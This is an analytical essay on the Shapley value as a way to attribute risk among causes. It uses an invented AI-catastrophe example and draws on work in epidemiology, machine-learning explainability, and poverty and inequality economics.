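A cause's Shapley value can be read as the expected fall in risk from removing that cause when all the causes are removed one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. No government or foundation works like this, and the average may not match the result of any order. In the three-cause example, ending the race has a Shapley value of 3.5 points, but it lowers the risk by 0, 1, 2 or 9 points, depending on the order.

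The average also gives little weight to the effect of removing a cause from the world as it is. With n causes, each is removed first in 1/n of the orders, so this effect gets a third of the weight in the three-cause example and a tenth in the stroke study. The rest of the weight in the stroke study falls on populations from which at least one other risk factor has already been removed, including some in which nobody smokes, has diabetes or has high blood pressure. These populations differ greatly from those in the available data, so estimates for them depend heavily on the fitted models.

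Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, point out that neither attributable fractions nor average attributable fractions represent the proportion of cases that each exposure caused. For example, averaging splits the 6 points of risk that need misalignment, misuse and racing into 2 points for each, but every catastrophe behind those 6 points needs all three causes.

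The Shapley value can also divide totals that have nothing to do with causation. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano use it to rank the conditions that people had when they died of a disease such as COVID-19. They split each death equally among the person's conditions. In their invented example, six people die, five of them with at least one of three conditions. Diabetes and bronchitis each get 1.83 deaths and high blood pressure gets 1.33, for a total of 5.

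This equal split is the Shapley value of a game built from the death records. Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano defend it as a natural assumption when nobody can investigate each death in depth. But their index uses no data on survivors, so a harmless condition that half the population had would get a sizeable share of the deaths. The shares would add up correctly, but they wouldn't measure how many deaths removing each condition would have prevented. Any causal meaning a Shapley value has must come from the risk function, not from the averaging.

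The average need not weight every order equally. Ferguson and colleagues suggest sampling plausible orders more often, such as those that begin with the risk factors health programmes can most easily change. Feldman (2007) instead weights each order by the probability that it ranks the factors correctly by importance. If all orders are equally likely, the result is the ordinary average. Feldman's proportional alternative uses other probabilities, under which a factor's expected share equals its probability of being the most important.

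Such weights can greatly change the result in the three-cause example. Suppose an analyst is sure that no treaty will end the race before someone has dealt with misalignment or misuse. This rules out the two orders that begin with racing. If the other four are equally likely, racing's share drops from 29 to 6 percent, while misalignment rises to 54 percent and misuse to 40. These shares depend on a political forecast that may be wrong. Equal weights, if also read as a forecast, would mean that the end of the race is as likely to come first as last.

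## Do the Shapley axioms suit catastrophic risk?

Giving every order of removal the same weight makes a poor forecast, but game theorists defend it with axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable division should satisfy. They prove that the equally weighted average is the only rule that satisfies them all. People who use the Shapley value often cite this result to justify choosing it over its rivals. The result supports using it for AI risk only as far as the axioms make sense for a catastrophe.

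### The axioms and the proof

Shapley's 1953 paper, reissued as *A value for n-person games* (2009), derives the value from three axioms. Later papers, such as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), usually state them as four. In the following list, φ(i) is the share of cause i, and v(none) is zero.

- *Efficiency*: the shares of all the causes add up to v(N).
- *Symmetry*: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j).
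- *Null player*: if v(S with i) = v(S) for every set S without i, then φ(i) = 0.
- *Additivity*: if v and w are two risk functions for the same causes, each cause's share of v + w is its share of v plus its share of w.

If some risk remains without any of the causes, the analyst first subtracts it from every value of v. This doesn't change what any cause adds to the others, and the shares then add up to v(N) − v(none).

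To prove that only one rule satisfies all four axioms, we split the risk function into simpler functions, one for each joint term. In the three-cause example, one of these functions is 2 percent whenever misalignment and racing are both present, and zero otherwise. Misuse never changes its value, so misuse gets nothing by the null player axiom. Misalignment and racing are interchangeable in it, so they get equal shares by symmetry, which must be 1 point each by efficiency. The same reasoning splits every joint term equally among its causes. By additivity, a cause's share of the whole risk is the sum of its shares of the pieces, so racing must get 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 points. The Shapley value gives the same answer and satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

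The pieces don't have to be possible risks. For the two companies that plan to publish the same dangerous model, the joint term is −5 points, but a probability can't be negative. The proof therefore relies on how a rule treats functions that could never describe a catastrophe. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) showed that the axioms only need to apply to functions we can build by adding and subtracting copies of v restricted to fewer causes, rather than to every imaginable function. This requirement is much weaker, though some of these functions can still be negative.

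### Young's alternative

In 1985 the game theorist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without additivity. He kept efficiency and symmetry, and replaced the other two axioms with a condition on marginal contributions, the amounts a cause adds when it joins each set of other causes. If none of these amounts falls, the cause's share must not fall either. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a new proof from a weaker condition called *marginality*, which requires that a cause with the same marginal contributions in two risk functions get the same share of both. Two analysts who agree on what racing adds to every combination of other causes must then give it the same number of points, however much they disagree about misalignment and misuse.

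Pintér's method changes the risk function in steps until all the causes are interchangeable. In the three-cause example, doing this for racing takes two invented variants of the function.

| Causes present | Original | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| U | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| R | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M and U | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| M and R | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| U and R | 2% | 1% | 1% |
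| M, U and R | 12% | 10% | 9% |

In variant B the causes are interchangeable, so each gets 3 of the 9 points. Misuse has the same marginal contributions in variants A and B: nothing by itself, 1 point when it joins one other cause, and 8 when it joins both. It therefore gets 3 points in variant A too. Misalignment and racing are interchangeable in variant A, so they split the remaining 7 points equally and get 3.5 each. Racing has the same marginal contributions in the original as in variant A, so it must also get 3.5 points in the original.

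Young's theorem also works in some cases where Shapley's axioms are too weak. Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms do not single out one rule for strictly monotone functions, in which adding a cause always increases the risk. No cause in such a function is a null player, so the null-player axiom never applies, and a rule that gives every cause the same share satisfies all four axioms. Marginality excludes equal shares because they change whenever the total does.

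However, marginality holds only for shares measured in percentage points. Racing gets 3.5 points in both the original and variant A, but this is 29 percent of a 12-point risk and 35 percent of a 10-point one. The average attributable fractions that epidemiologists publish are shares of the total, so a factor's fraction can change even when only the other factors become more or less dangerous.

### Whether anyone needs to divide the total

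Efficiency makes sense in a cooperative game because the players have earned something together and have to divide it, but no one has to divide a 12 percent risk among its causes.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin went further and argued that such a division is often meaningless. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would not show who contributed more. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce an event, nobody can say how much of it is due to each. By this standard, an analyst could assign only 3 of the 12 points in the three-cause example: the 2 that misalignment produces by itself and the 1 that misuse produces by itself. The Shapley value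 divides the other 9 by splitting each joint term equally among the causes it needs, and no experiment could show that a different split was wrong.

Lewontin's argument about individual events might not apply to a risk, which is a probability, but he also objected to dividing the variation in a population among causes. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, makes a similar distinction between individuals and populations. It makes no sense to credit either genes or environment with a trait of one organism, but one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Lewontin's objection was that the variation due to genes depends on which environments the organisms live in, and that giving them all the same environment can even increase the total variation. He wanted biologists to study the "norm of reaction" instead, a table of the trait that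 each genotype develops in each environment. The risk function is a table of the same kind, and the Shapley value reduces it to one number per cause.

Krieger uses County Health Rankings as an example of what can happen when people insist on percentages that add up to 100. The project, which compares the health of American counties, attributes 40 percent of health to social and economic factors, 30 percent to behaviour, 20 percent to clinical care and 10 percent to the physical environment. It based these weights on expert opinion, earlier research and its own analysis of differences between counties. Researchers who tested the model took the results as support for the weights, although the four factors explained an average of 54 percent of the differences between counties in the same state, and only 2.7 percent in Arizona.

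Krieger's deeper objection is that explaining differences in an outcome is not the same as explaining its causes. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, smoking would explain none of the differences in who gets lung cancer, and the disease would look genetic. Similarly, if every leading AI company is racing, racing can't explain why one has a disaster and another does not. Jha and Glied (2020) also conclude that dividing health into factors that add up to 100 percent is not useful for guiding policy.

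The Shapley value avoids part of this criticism because it compares what would happen with and without each cause, but the objection that the causes overlap still applies. Krieger prefers estimates of what a particular change would achieve, such as one study's finding that a $15 minimum wage in New York City could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. That figure doesn't need to be added to the estimates for other policies.

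The best reply is still that courts and insurers have a total to divide. Suppose a different company is responsible for each cause in the three-cause example, and one insurer covers all three companies against a disaster that would cost $1 billion. The premiums have to cover the expected payout of $120 million, but if the insurer charged each company for its first-removal effect, it would collect $270 million.

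Sun and Sundararajan (2011) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that efficiency corresponds to the budget-balance rule in cost sharing. In their example, a manufacturer buys a part from abroad, and its spending is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the new values of the other two gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. The Shapley value gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86. The company could use these shares to apportion blame or bonuses between the department that decides how much to buy and the one that negotiates the price.

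Still, an insurer can justify its premiums as a fair way to raise $120 million without claiming that each company causes a separate portion of the risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would be no claims to pay or damages to award. A foundation has a budget to divide, but it need not spend in proportion to each cause's share of the risk. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* warns that funding research in proportion to the losses officially assigned to each cause can overlook other ways to prevent those losses.

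Game theorists don't always treat the Shapley value as a way to divide a total. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects. On this reading, it matters little whether the values add up to the total. But a coalition can be formed at random in more than one way. If we toss a coin to decide whether each of the other causes is present, the expected contributions are 4.5 points for misalignment, 3 for misuse and 3 for racing. This average is the *Banzhaf value*. It satisfies symmetry, null player and additivity, but here the values add up to 10.5 points instead of 12. Someone with no money to divide has little reason to prefer the Shapley value of 3.5 points for racing to the Banzhaf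 value of 3.

Shares that add up to the total risk can also be hard to interpret if some factors reduce that risk. In *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend the method to other economists but warn that treating shares as proportions can be misleading when some contributions are negative. If the total risk were 12 points and safety inspections had a Shapley value of −3 points, the other factors would add up to 15 points, or 125 percent of the total.

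### Breaking the tie between racing and misuse

Racing and misuse each get 3.5 points, although misuse can cause a catastrophe by itself and racing can't. The symmetry axiom requires an equal split within each joint term, but it doesn't directly require this tie, because the two causes are not interchangeable.

The argument for an equal split is that the risk function contains no reason to favour either cause. It gives the probability of catastrophe for each combination of causes, but not which cause came first, who intended harm or who could have prevented it. Shapley acknowledged in *A value for n-person games* that the theory assumes a function of this kind adequately represents a game. That may be reasonable for players who care only about money. But a court would usually treat a group that set out to kill people differently from a company that released its product too early, even if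 the disaster needed both.

People also tend to single out a cause that all the cases have in common. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss an example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, about beetles that grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that temperature is the better explanation, because every long-winged beetle needs it but none needs a particular mutation. For a beetle with one mutation, the Shapley value nevertheless splits the result equally between mutation and temperature. For a beetle with both, temperature gets two-thirds and each mutation gets one-sixth. The Shapley value can therefore reflect that one cause is a substitute for another, but only if both are present in the case under study.

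Analysts who want to break the tie can drop symmetry. The *asymmetric Shapley values* of Frye, Rowat and Feige average only over orders that fit what is known about causation. If racing makes misalignment worse, for example, an analyst might use only the three orders that remove racing before misalignment. *Weighted Shapley values* give each cause a weight and split every joint term in proportion to the weights. An analyst might double the weight of misuse because it is intentional, or the weight of racing because governments can control it. The table shows the results in percentage points.

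| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Racing always goes before misalignment | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Misalignment always goes before racing | 8.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Misuse has double weight | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Racing has double weight | 4.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Every row adds up to 12 points, and any of the three causes can come first. Kumar and colleagues consider asymmetric values significantly limited because they depend so much on what the analyst assumes about the causal order. Equal weights are a choice too, but at least everyone can agree on what they are. A court can defend unequal weights if the law already treats intentional harm as worse than carelessness. If the aim is only to describe the risk, it is hard to see what would make a weight of 2 for misuse correct and 3 wrong.

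### Causes that work through other causes

The null player axiom is hard to object to, since a cause that never makes a difference should get no share of the risk. But whether a cause makes a difference can depend on how the analyst defines v.

Suppose, leaving misuse aside, that companies build misaligned systems only because they are racing, and that these systems create a 10 percent risk. One analyst counts misalignment as "present" when companies have built misaligned systems. The risk is then 10 percent if such systems exist and zero if they don't, whether or not there is a race. Racing is therefore a null player and gets no share of the risk.

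Another analyst counts misalignment as "present" when nobody has found a quick way to align AI systems. Careful companies can still align theirs slowly, so the risk is zero without a race. The 10 percent risk now needs both causes, so each gets 5 points. An analyst who uses the same risk function but always removes the root cause first would give all 10 points to racing. All three analysts respect the null player axiom and agree about what is happening in the world.

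Kumar and colleagues describe the same argument among researchers who explain machine-learning models. It concerns inputs that don't affect a model's output directly but are correlated with others that do. Some want to give these inputs a share, because that can expose a lender whose model discriminates through a proxy such as an applicant's neighbourhood. Others find it paradoxical to give a share to something the model doesn't use.

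A share of zero also doesn't prove that a cause is a null player. Suppose publishing AI models lowers the risk from 2 to 0 percent when there is no race, because outside researchers find the flaws, but raises it from 3 to 5 percent during a race, because attackers get the models too. Publication's contributions of −2 and +2 points average to a share of zero, yet ending publication during a race would lower the risk by 2 points.

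*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that in machine learning, an input that is relevant to a prediction can likewise have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a larger value. This doesn't violate the axiom, because an input can be irrelevant to one prediction and still affect others. But this is a reason not to use the shares to decide which causes are safe to ignore.

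### Adding risks and multiplying them

Additivity suits expected deaths. If a model of AI risk includes an engineered pandemic and an attack on power grids, the expected deaths from both are the sum of the expected deaths from each, even if the two disasters are related. Additivity guarantees that dividing each total among the causes and then adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the combined total. Sun and Sundararajan defend the axiom by arguing that if a system consists of independent processes whose effects add up, it shouldn't matter whether we analyse them together or separately.

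Probabilities don't always add up like this. If two independent catastrophes each have a 12 percent probability, the chance of at least one is 22.6 percent, not 24. Dividing each risk separately would therefore assign the causes more percentage points in total than there are in the combined risk.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games often has no useful meaning, and quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms. Without additivity, many more rules are possible. One gives nothing to null players and divides the total equally among everyone else. It satisfies the other three axioms, though it fails Young's marginality. In the three-cause example, every cause makes a difference to some combination, so each would get 4 points, and racing would rank equal with misalignment.

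Another problem is that each cause's share depends on whether we divide the risk or its logarithm. Forecasters often compare small probabilities by multiplying, and might say that racing makes a catastrophe four times as likely. To turn multiplication into addition, an analyst can take the logarithm of every value of v before dividing it among the causes. Zero has no logarithm, so suppose that every combination in the three-cause example has an extra 0.1 percent of background risk. The ordinary Shapley values remain 5, 3.5 and 3.5 points. If we divide the logarithm of the risk instead, misalignment gets 50 percent, misuse 36 percent and racing 14 percent.

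Racing's share falls so much because the multiplicative scale gives more weight to increases that start from a low risk. Misuse by itself multiplies the risk by 11, from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. Racing, added to misalignment and misuse, raises it from 3.1 to 12.1 percent, which is 9 times as many points but multiplies the risk by only about 4. The shares on each scale satisfy all four axioms, so the axioms don't determine which scale to use. Someone who cares about lives lost has a good reason to use ordinary probabilities, since each extra point of risk adds the same number of expected deaths.

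The Shapley value can be justified even where additivity makes no sense. Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality Decomposition Values*, found that the usual assumption of linearity fails for measures of income inequality and used a *potential* instead. This method assigns a number to each set of causes, with zero for the empty set, and a cause's share is the amount by which the number falls when that cause is removed. If the shares must add up to the risk for every set, only one assignment of numbers works. In the three-cause example, the potential is 6.5 with all the causes present, 1.5 without misalignment, 3 without misuse and 3 without racing. The shares are therefore 5 for misalignment and 3.5 each for misuse and racing, the same as the Shapley values.

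All these results assume that a cause is either present or absent, but racing comes in degrees. Sun and Sundararajan prove that, for some functions of continuous variables, only one method satisfies their axioms, which include additivity and a version of the null player axiom. These functions can combine terms such as quantity times price with separate functions of each variable. For other functions, more than one method satisfies the axioms. Their proof would not apply if, for example, the risk depended on the amount of misuse times the square of the intensity of racing.

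### Worlds nobody can describe

Every version of the theorem takes v, the risk under each combination of causes, as given. With ten causes, v has 1,024 values, and 1,013 of them are for worlds that lack at least two of the causes.

Some of these worlds are very hard to imagine. In the three-cause example, v(R) is the risk in a world where companies race to build AI, all their systems do what the developers intended, and nobody uses one to do harm. The example sets this risk at zero. If an expert put it at 2 percent because of accidents, racing's share would rise to 4.2 points, while misuse's would fall to 3.2 and misalignment's to 4.7. This estimate, about a world nobody will ever observe, would break the tie between racing and misuse even if the expert agreed with everyone else about the present risk and the effect of removing any one cause.

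Machine-learning researchers have to fill in similar gaps. To calculate the value of a set of inputs, they need the model's output when the other inputs are missing, so they usually substitute other values for them. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Changing only the third creates a combination that the model wasn't trained on and that can't occur in real data, so its output may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. They also report that other researchers have built models that discriminate against real people but behave fairly on these artificial combinations, so Shapley-based explanations make the models look fair.

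The alternative is to substitute only values that are plausible given the known inputs. This requires a separate probability distribution for each of the 2ⁿ sets of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the comparison with games is itself mistaken, because any group of players might form a coalition, while some sets of inputs should have no bearing on an explanation.

Defenders of the method have replied to parts of this criticism. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, reports an argument that unrealistic combinations are acceptable when the goal is to explain a model, because we can calculate a model's output for any inputs, whether or not they occur together in nature. Watson accepts this for questions about a model, but not for questions about the system it represents, where changing one thing may change others. Watson also argues that the right explanation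 depends on who wants it and why. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want a comparison only with people of similar age and income.

This reply helps someone who has built a computer model of AI risk. The model has a definite output for every combination of causes, so its Shapley values are facts about the model. They are also facts about AI only if the model is right about worlds very different from ours, and there may be no evidence to check it against.

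Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based explanations but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for release. A proof of uniqueness could easily encourage the same misplaced trust in shares of AI risk. The theorem proves that anyone who accepts the axioms and the figures in the three-cause example must give racing 3.5 points, but not that anyone should accept the axioms. A judge dividing damages needs shares that add up to the total, but may reject symmetry because one defendant meant to do harm. An official deciding whether to support a treaty to end the race has nothing to divide, and would learn more from knowing that ending it would cut the risk from 12 to 3 percent.

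## What economists learned from splitting inequality and poverty

Nobody can observe a world with racing but no misalignment, so most values of an AI risk function are guesses. Economists who study poverty and inequality, by contrast, have household surveys of what people earn. Once they have decided what "removing" a factor means, they can calculate exactly how removing any combination of factors would change poverty or inequality. If the shares they assign to each factor are still hard to interpret, missing data can't be the only reason.

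The usual method is the *Shorrocks decomposition*, which the economist Anthony Shorrocks circulated in a draft in 1999 and published in 2013. It applies the Shapley value to a statistic written as a function of several factors, which take the place of causes. The statistic can be a poverty rate, a measure of inequality or anything else that a computer can recalculate with some factors missing. The factors can be sources of income, changes between two years, or personal attributes. For example, *A Regression-Based Shapley Decomposition for Inequality Measures* applies a version of the method to wages in France, with gender as one of the attributes.

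### Growth, redistribution and the residual

When poverty falls, average income may have grown, or the poor may have gained a larger part of it. Shorrocks used his method to separate the two effects, a problem that Datt and Ravallion (1992), in *Growth and redistribution components of changes in poverty measures*, had already studied in Brazil and India. If the poverty line is fixed, the poverty rate P depends on mean income μ and on the relative distribution L, which describes how people's incomes compare with the mean. Datt and Ravallion changed one of these at a time and held the other at its level in a reference year. With the first year as the reference, the formulas are:

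growth effect = P(μ₂, L₁) − P(μ₁, L₁)

redistribution effect = P(μ₁, L₂) − P(μ₁, L₁)

residual = total change in P − growth effect − redistribution effect

The following invented poverty rates show where the residual comes from.

| | Old distribution | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Old mean income | 30% | 24% |
| New mean income | 20% | 18% |

Poverty fell by 12 points, from 30 to 18 percent. Measured from the first year, growth lowers poverty by 10 points and redistribution lowers it by 6. Together that is 4 points more than the actual fall, so the residual is +4. Measured from the second year, growth lowers poverty by 6 points and redistribution lowers it by 2. Together that is 4 points less than the actual fall, so the residual is −4. In the simplest case, 4 percent of the population would have escaped poverty through either change alone. The first calculation counts these people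 twice and the second leaves them out.

Averaging over the two orders removes the residual. If growth comes first, it gets 10 points and redistribution gets 2. If redistribution comes first, each gets 6. The averages are 8 for growth and 4 for redistribution, which add up to 12. Datt and Ravallion knew this but rejected averaging as arbitrary. Shorrocks's framework justifies it, since averaging follows from treating the two factors alike in every order.

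Economists still use both approaches. *DRDECOMP*, a program for the statistical software Stata, calculates growth and redistribution effects by averaging over all orders. But *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a 2013 World Bank handbook, reports the interaction in a separate column in its table on poverty in Georgia between 2003 and 2006.

Muller (2008), in *Clarifying Poverty Decomposition*, argues that a zero residual does not necessarily mean that a method is good. If we could follow mean income and the income distribution from day to day, we could add up the small effects of each factor over the whole period and divide the total exactly, because their joint effect over a very short time is negligible. Each factor's contribution would then be an integral along the path that the economy took.

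In the invented example, if all the growth happened before any redistribution, the integrals give 10 points to growth and 2 to redistribution. If the redistribution happened first, they give 6 to each. The averaged split, 8 points to growth and 4 to redistribution, is exact only for some paths. Economists usually have data for the first and last years but not for the path between them, so every formula they use is an approximation. Muller regards some residual as a natural result of this. A method that always produces a residual of zero can be just as inaccurate without showing the error in the table.

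### When every attribute gets the same share

Shorrocks also showed that if an economist divides poverty by n attributes at once, such as region, age and education, each attribute accounts for exactly 1/n of the total, whatever the data. This should worry anyone who wants to read the shares as explanations.

Suppose that 20 percent of a population is poor and that three-quarters of the poor live in the countryside. Eliminating poverty in a group, such as rural people or the old, here means removing its poor members from the count. A poor old villager is removed when either rural poverty or poverty among the old is eliminated, whichever comes first. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so half of this person's poverty is attributed to region and half to age. Every other poor person's poverty is split the same way, so region and age each account for 10 percentage points. If an economist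 adds month of birth as a third attribute, region, age and month of birth each account for a third of all poverty.

An economist therefore learns nothing about region or age from their totals. The figures within each attribute show only how the poor are distributed. The countryside gets 7.5 of region's 10 points and the towns get 2.5 because three-quarters of the poor are rural. The arithmetic is the same as for the death records described earlier, where each death was split equally among the patient's conditions. To learn whether living in the countryside makes people poor, an economist would need a different function, such as one that gives the poverty rate if rural workers earned urban wages.

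### Two ways to remove an income

Even when the factors are sources of income, the shares depend on the baseline. Chantreuil and Trannoy give an example with three people.

| | Wages | Capital income | Social allowances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 17 | 1 | 23 |
| Person 3 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 35 |

They measure inequality with the Gini index, which is zero when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. For three people it has a simple formula:

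Gini index = 2 × (highest income − lowest income) ÷ (3 × total income)

The Gini index for the three total incomes is 2 × 21 ÷ 216, or 0.194. There are two obvious ways to remove a source such as capital income. One is to set it to zero, so that people live on their other income. The other is to equalise it, so that each person receives the average of 17. The table shows the Gini index for every combination of sources under each baseline.

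| Sources left as they are | Others set to zero | Others equalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Wages | 0.178 | 0.037 |
| Capital | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Allowances | 0.222 | 0.019 |
| Wages and capital | 0.202 | 0.185 |
| Wages and allowances | 0.159 | 0.046 |
| Capital and allowances | 0.199 | 0.157 |
| All three | 0.194 | 0.194 |

Averaging over the six orders gives these shares of the total inequality.

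| Source | Part of all income | Share with zero baseline | Share with equalised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 20.8% | 23.7% | 18.3% |
| Capital | 70.8% | 42.0% | 75.4% |
| Allowances | 8.3% | 34.3% | 6.3% |

These figures follow from the incomes in the first table and correct some misprints in the paper. The paper gives the second person's wage as 45, but its values for the subsets imply 5. It also gives the total Gini index as 42/207 instead of 42/216, and the value for capital alone under the equalised baseline as 21/108 instead of 16/108.

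The share of allowances is more than five times as large under the zero baseline as under the equalised one. Allowances are small but unequal relative to their size, since the third person gets three times as much as the second. When the other sources are set to zero, allowances are the only income, and the Gini index rises to 0.222, the highest value in the table. When the other sources are equalised, the same differences of one or two units are small compared with an average income of 24.

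The zero baseline also gives allowances a positive share even though they reduce actual inequality. Without them, the Gini index would rise from 0.194 to 0.202. Adding them to wages alone or to capital alone also lowers the index. Their positive share comes entirely from the step between no income and allowances alone. When nobody has any income, the Gini formula divides zero by zero, and economists set the index to zero by convention.

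Chantreuil and Trannoy think equalising is probably closer to the spirit of measuring inequality. But both baselines could matter to a government, because each shows the effect of a different policy. Abolishing allowances would raise inequality, while paying everyone the same allowance would lower it from 0.194 to 0.185.

### Earnings in Britain and the United States

The baseline matters just as much in real data. In *Shapley Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, Sastre and Trannoy (2000) calculated both versions for the Gini index of British households' pre-tax income in 1995.

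| Source | Part of all income | Share with zero baseline | Share with equalised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 71.8% | 24.9% | 83.6% |
| Capital income | 11.4% | 60.9% | 11.8% |
| Transfers, such as pensions and benefits | 16.8% | 14.2% | 4.6% |

A politician who wanted to tax wealth could cite the first set of shares, and one who wanted to narrow the wage gap could cite the second, although both sets come from the same survey, index and averaging rule. Capital income gets such a large share with the zero baseline because many households have little or none of it, so a country that lived on capital income alone would be extremely unequal. In American data for 1994, capital income accounted for 67.9 percent of inequality with the zero baseline, and earnings accounted for slightly less than zero.

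Sastre and Trannoy chose the equalised baseline because its results looked more sensible and were more stable. With the zero baseline, the share attributed to transfers in Britain ranged from −2.5 to 47.2 percent, depending on how finely they divided the other sources, but with the equalised baseline it stayed between 4.1 and 5.5 percent. They concluded that applying the method mechanically can produce "odd results".

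Their choice is reasonable, but it doesn't solve a problem that both baselines share. Transfers depend on earnings, because people who lose their jobs can claim benefits. But in the calculations, households that lose their earnings keep the same benefits as before. Sastre and Trannoy acknowledge this and quote other economists who warn that such results are easy to misinterpret, because the method does not distinguish causes from their effects.

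### Negative shares

Suppose one person earns 10 and another earns 30, and the government gives each of them 20. The grant lowers the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.125. With the zero baseline, the grant contributes 0 by itself and −0.125 when added to earnings, for an average of −0.0625. It therefore accounts for −50 percent of the remaining inequality, and earnings account for 150 percent. With the equalised baseline, removing the grant means giving everyone the average grant, which they already receive, so the grant accounts for none of the inequality and earnings account for 100 percent.

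Chantreuil and Trannoy prove that with the zero baseline, an income source that pays everyone the same amount always has a negative share under a *relative* index such as the Gini, which doesn't change when everyone's income doubles. Its share is zero under an *absolute* index such as the variance, which doesn't change when everyone receives the same extra sum. They consider the negative share appropriate because such a source makes relative incomes more equal.

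Negative shares can also describe opposing trends. Baye's *Growth and Redistribution Effects of Poverty Changes in Cameroon* studied a large rise in poverty between 1984 and 1996. The growth component, which reflects the change in average income, was larger than the whole rise, so the redistribution component had to be negative. This makes sense if the growth component is read as an effect that redistribution partly offset, rather than as a "part" of the rise.

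Sastre and Trannoy's results for taxes are harder to interpret. Taxes accounted for +1.1 percent of the inequality in income after tax in the British data and −0.8 percent in the American data. Each share is an average that gives equal weight to two comparisons. The first compares actual taxes with a poll tax, under which every household pays the same sum. Taxes that increase with income reduce inequality in this comparison, which contributes a negative amount to their share. In the second, all households have the same income before tax but still pay their actual, unequal taxes, so taxes create inequality. This second effect was slightly larger in the British data, which made the share positive.

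These figures are small because they are averages of two large effects in opposite directions, so they do not mean that taxes hardly affect inequality. One of those effects comes from a hypothetical case in which households with identical incomes pay very different amounts of tax.

Including taxes also changed the other shares. In a version of the method that groups related sources, British capital income accounted for 5.5 percent of inequality before tax and −2.7 percent after tax, although households' capital income was the same in both calculations. Sastre and Trannoy attributed the change to the method and called it "a rather uncomfortable result".

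### One set of shares for every index

Long before proposing the Shapley method, Shorrocks had tried to settle the shares with axioms. Shorrocks (1982), in *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, proposed a number of basic principles for dividing inequality among sources of income. Chantreuil and Trannoy list them as six axioms, which require the following:

- The shares add up to the total inequality.
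- Small changes in a source have small effects on its share, and the names of the sources make no difference.
- The names of the people make no difference.
- If there are only two sources, and they pay the same amounts to different people, they get equal shares.
- A source that pays everyone the same gets nothing.
- A source's share does not depend on how finely the economist divides the rest of income.

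Only one rule satisfies all six:

share of a source = covariance of that source with total income ÷ variance of total income

The covariance is high if people with large total incomes also tend to receive a lot from the source. In the three-person example, the formula gives 18.9 percent to wages, 75.7 to capital and 5.4 to allowances.

Under the last axiom, a source's share can't depend on how the other income is divided, so it can depend only on that source and on total income. When an economist splits wages into basic pay and bonuses, the shares of the two parts must add up to the old share of wages, because the other sources' shares haven't changed. A source's share must therefore be a weighted sum of what each person receives from it, and the other axioms determine the weights.

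The formula does not depend on the index, so an economist who switches from the Gini index to another measure of inequality gets the same percentages, even though the two measures define inequality differently. Shorrocks considered this attractive for applied research. Chantreuil and Trannoy disagree, because indices differ in how much weight they give to the rich and the poor.

They illustrate the point with ten people who have two sources of income. Eight of them receive 1 from each source. The other two receive 100 and 892 from the first source, and 484 and 508 from the second. The sources therefore differ only in how they divide 992 between the two richest people. The variance is very sensitive to differences at the top, and the first source accounts for 58.2 percent of it (the paper prints 59.9). The Gini index is less sensitive to them, and the first source accounts for only 52.3 percent.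 There seems to be no reason why someone who chose the Gini index should have to report the variance's figure of 58.2 percent.

The Shapley value avoids this by giving up the last axiom. Its shares change with the index, but they also change when an economist merges or splits the other sources. For the variance, the Shapley shares equal the covariance shares. Both baselines give the same result because paying everyone the same extra sum doesn't change the variance. For the Gini index, economists still have to choose a baseline. In the three-person example, the equalised shares of 18.3, 75.4 and 6.3 percent are close to the covariance shares, but the zero-baseline shares are not.

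### What the user still has to choose

Economists have not abandoned the method despite this. In their August 2025 note, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Audoly and colleagues call it an underused tool and recommend it especially for models that simulate how people decide to work, save or buy a house. The inputs in such models interact, yet researchers often report just one order of removal, or a set of separate effects that don't add up to the total. Averaging over all orders at least prevents them from choosing, even unintentionally, the order that suits their argument.

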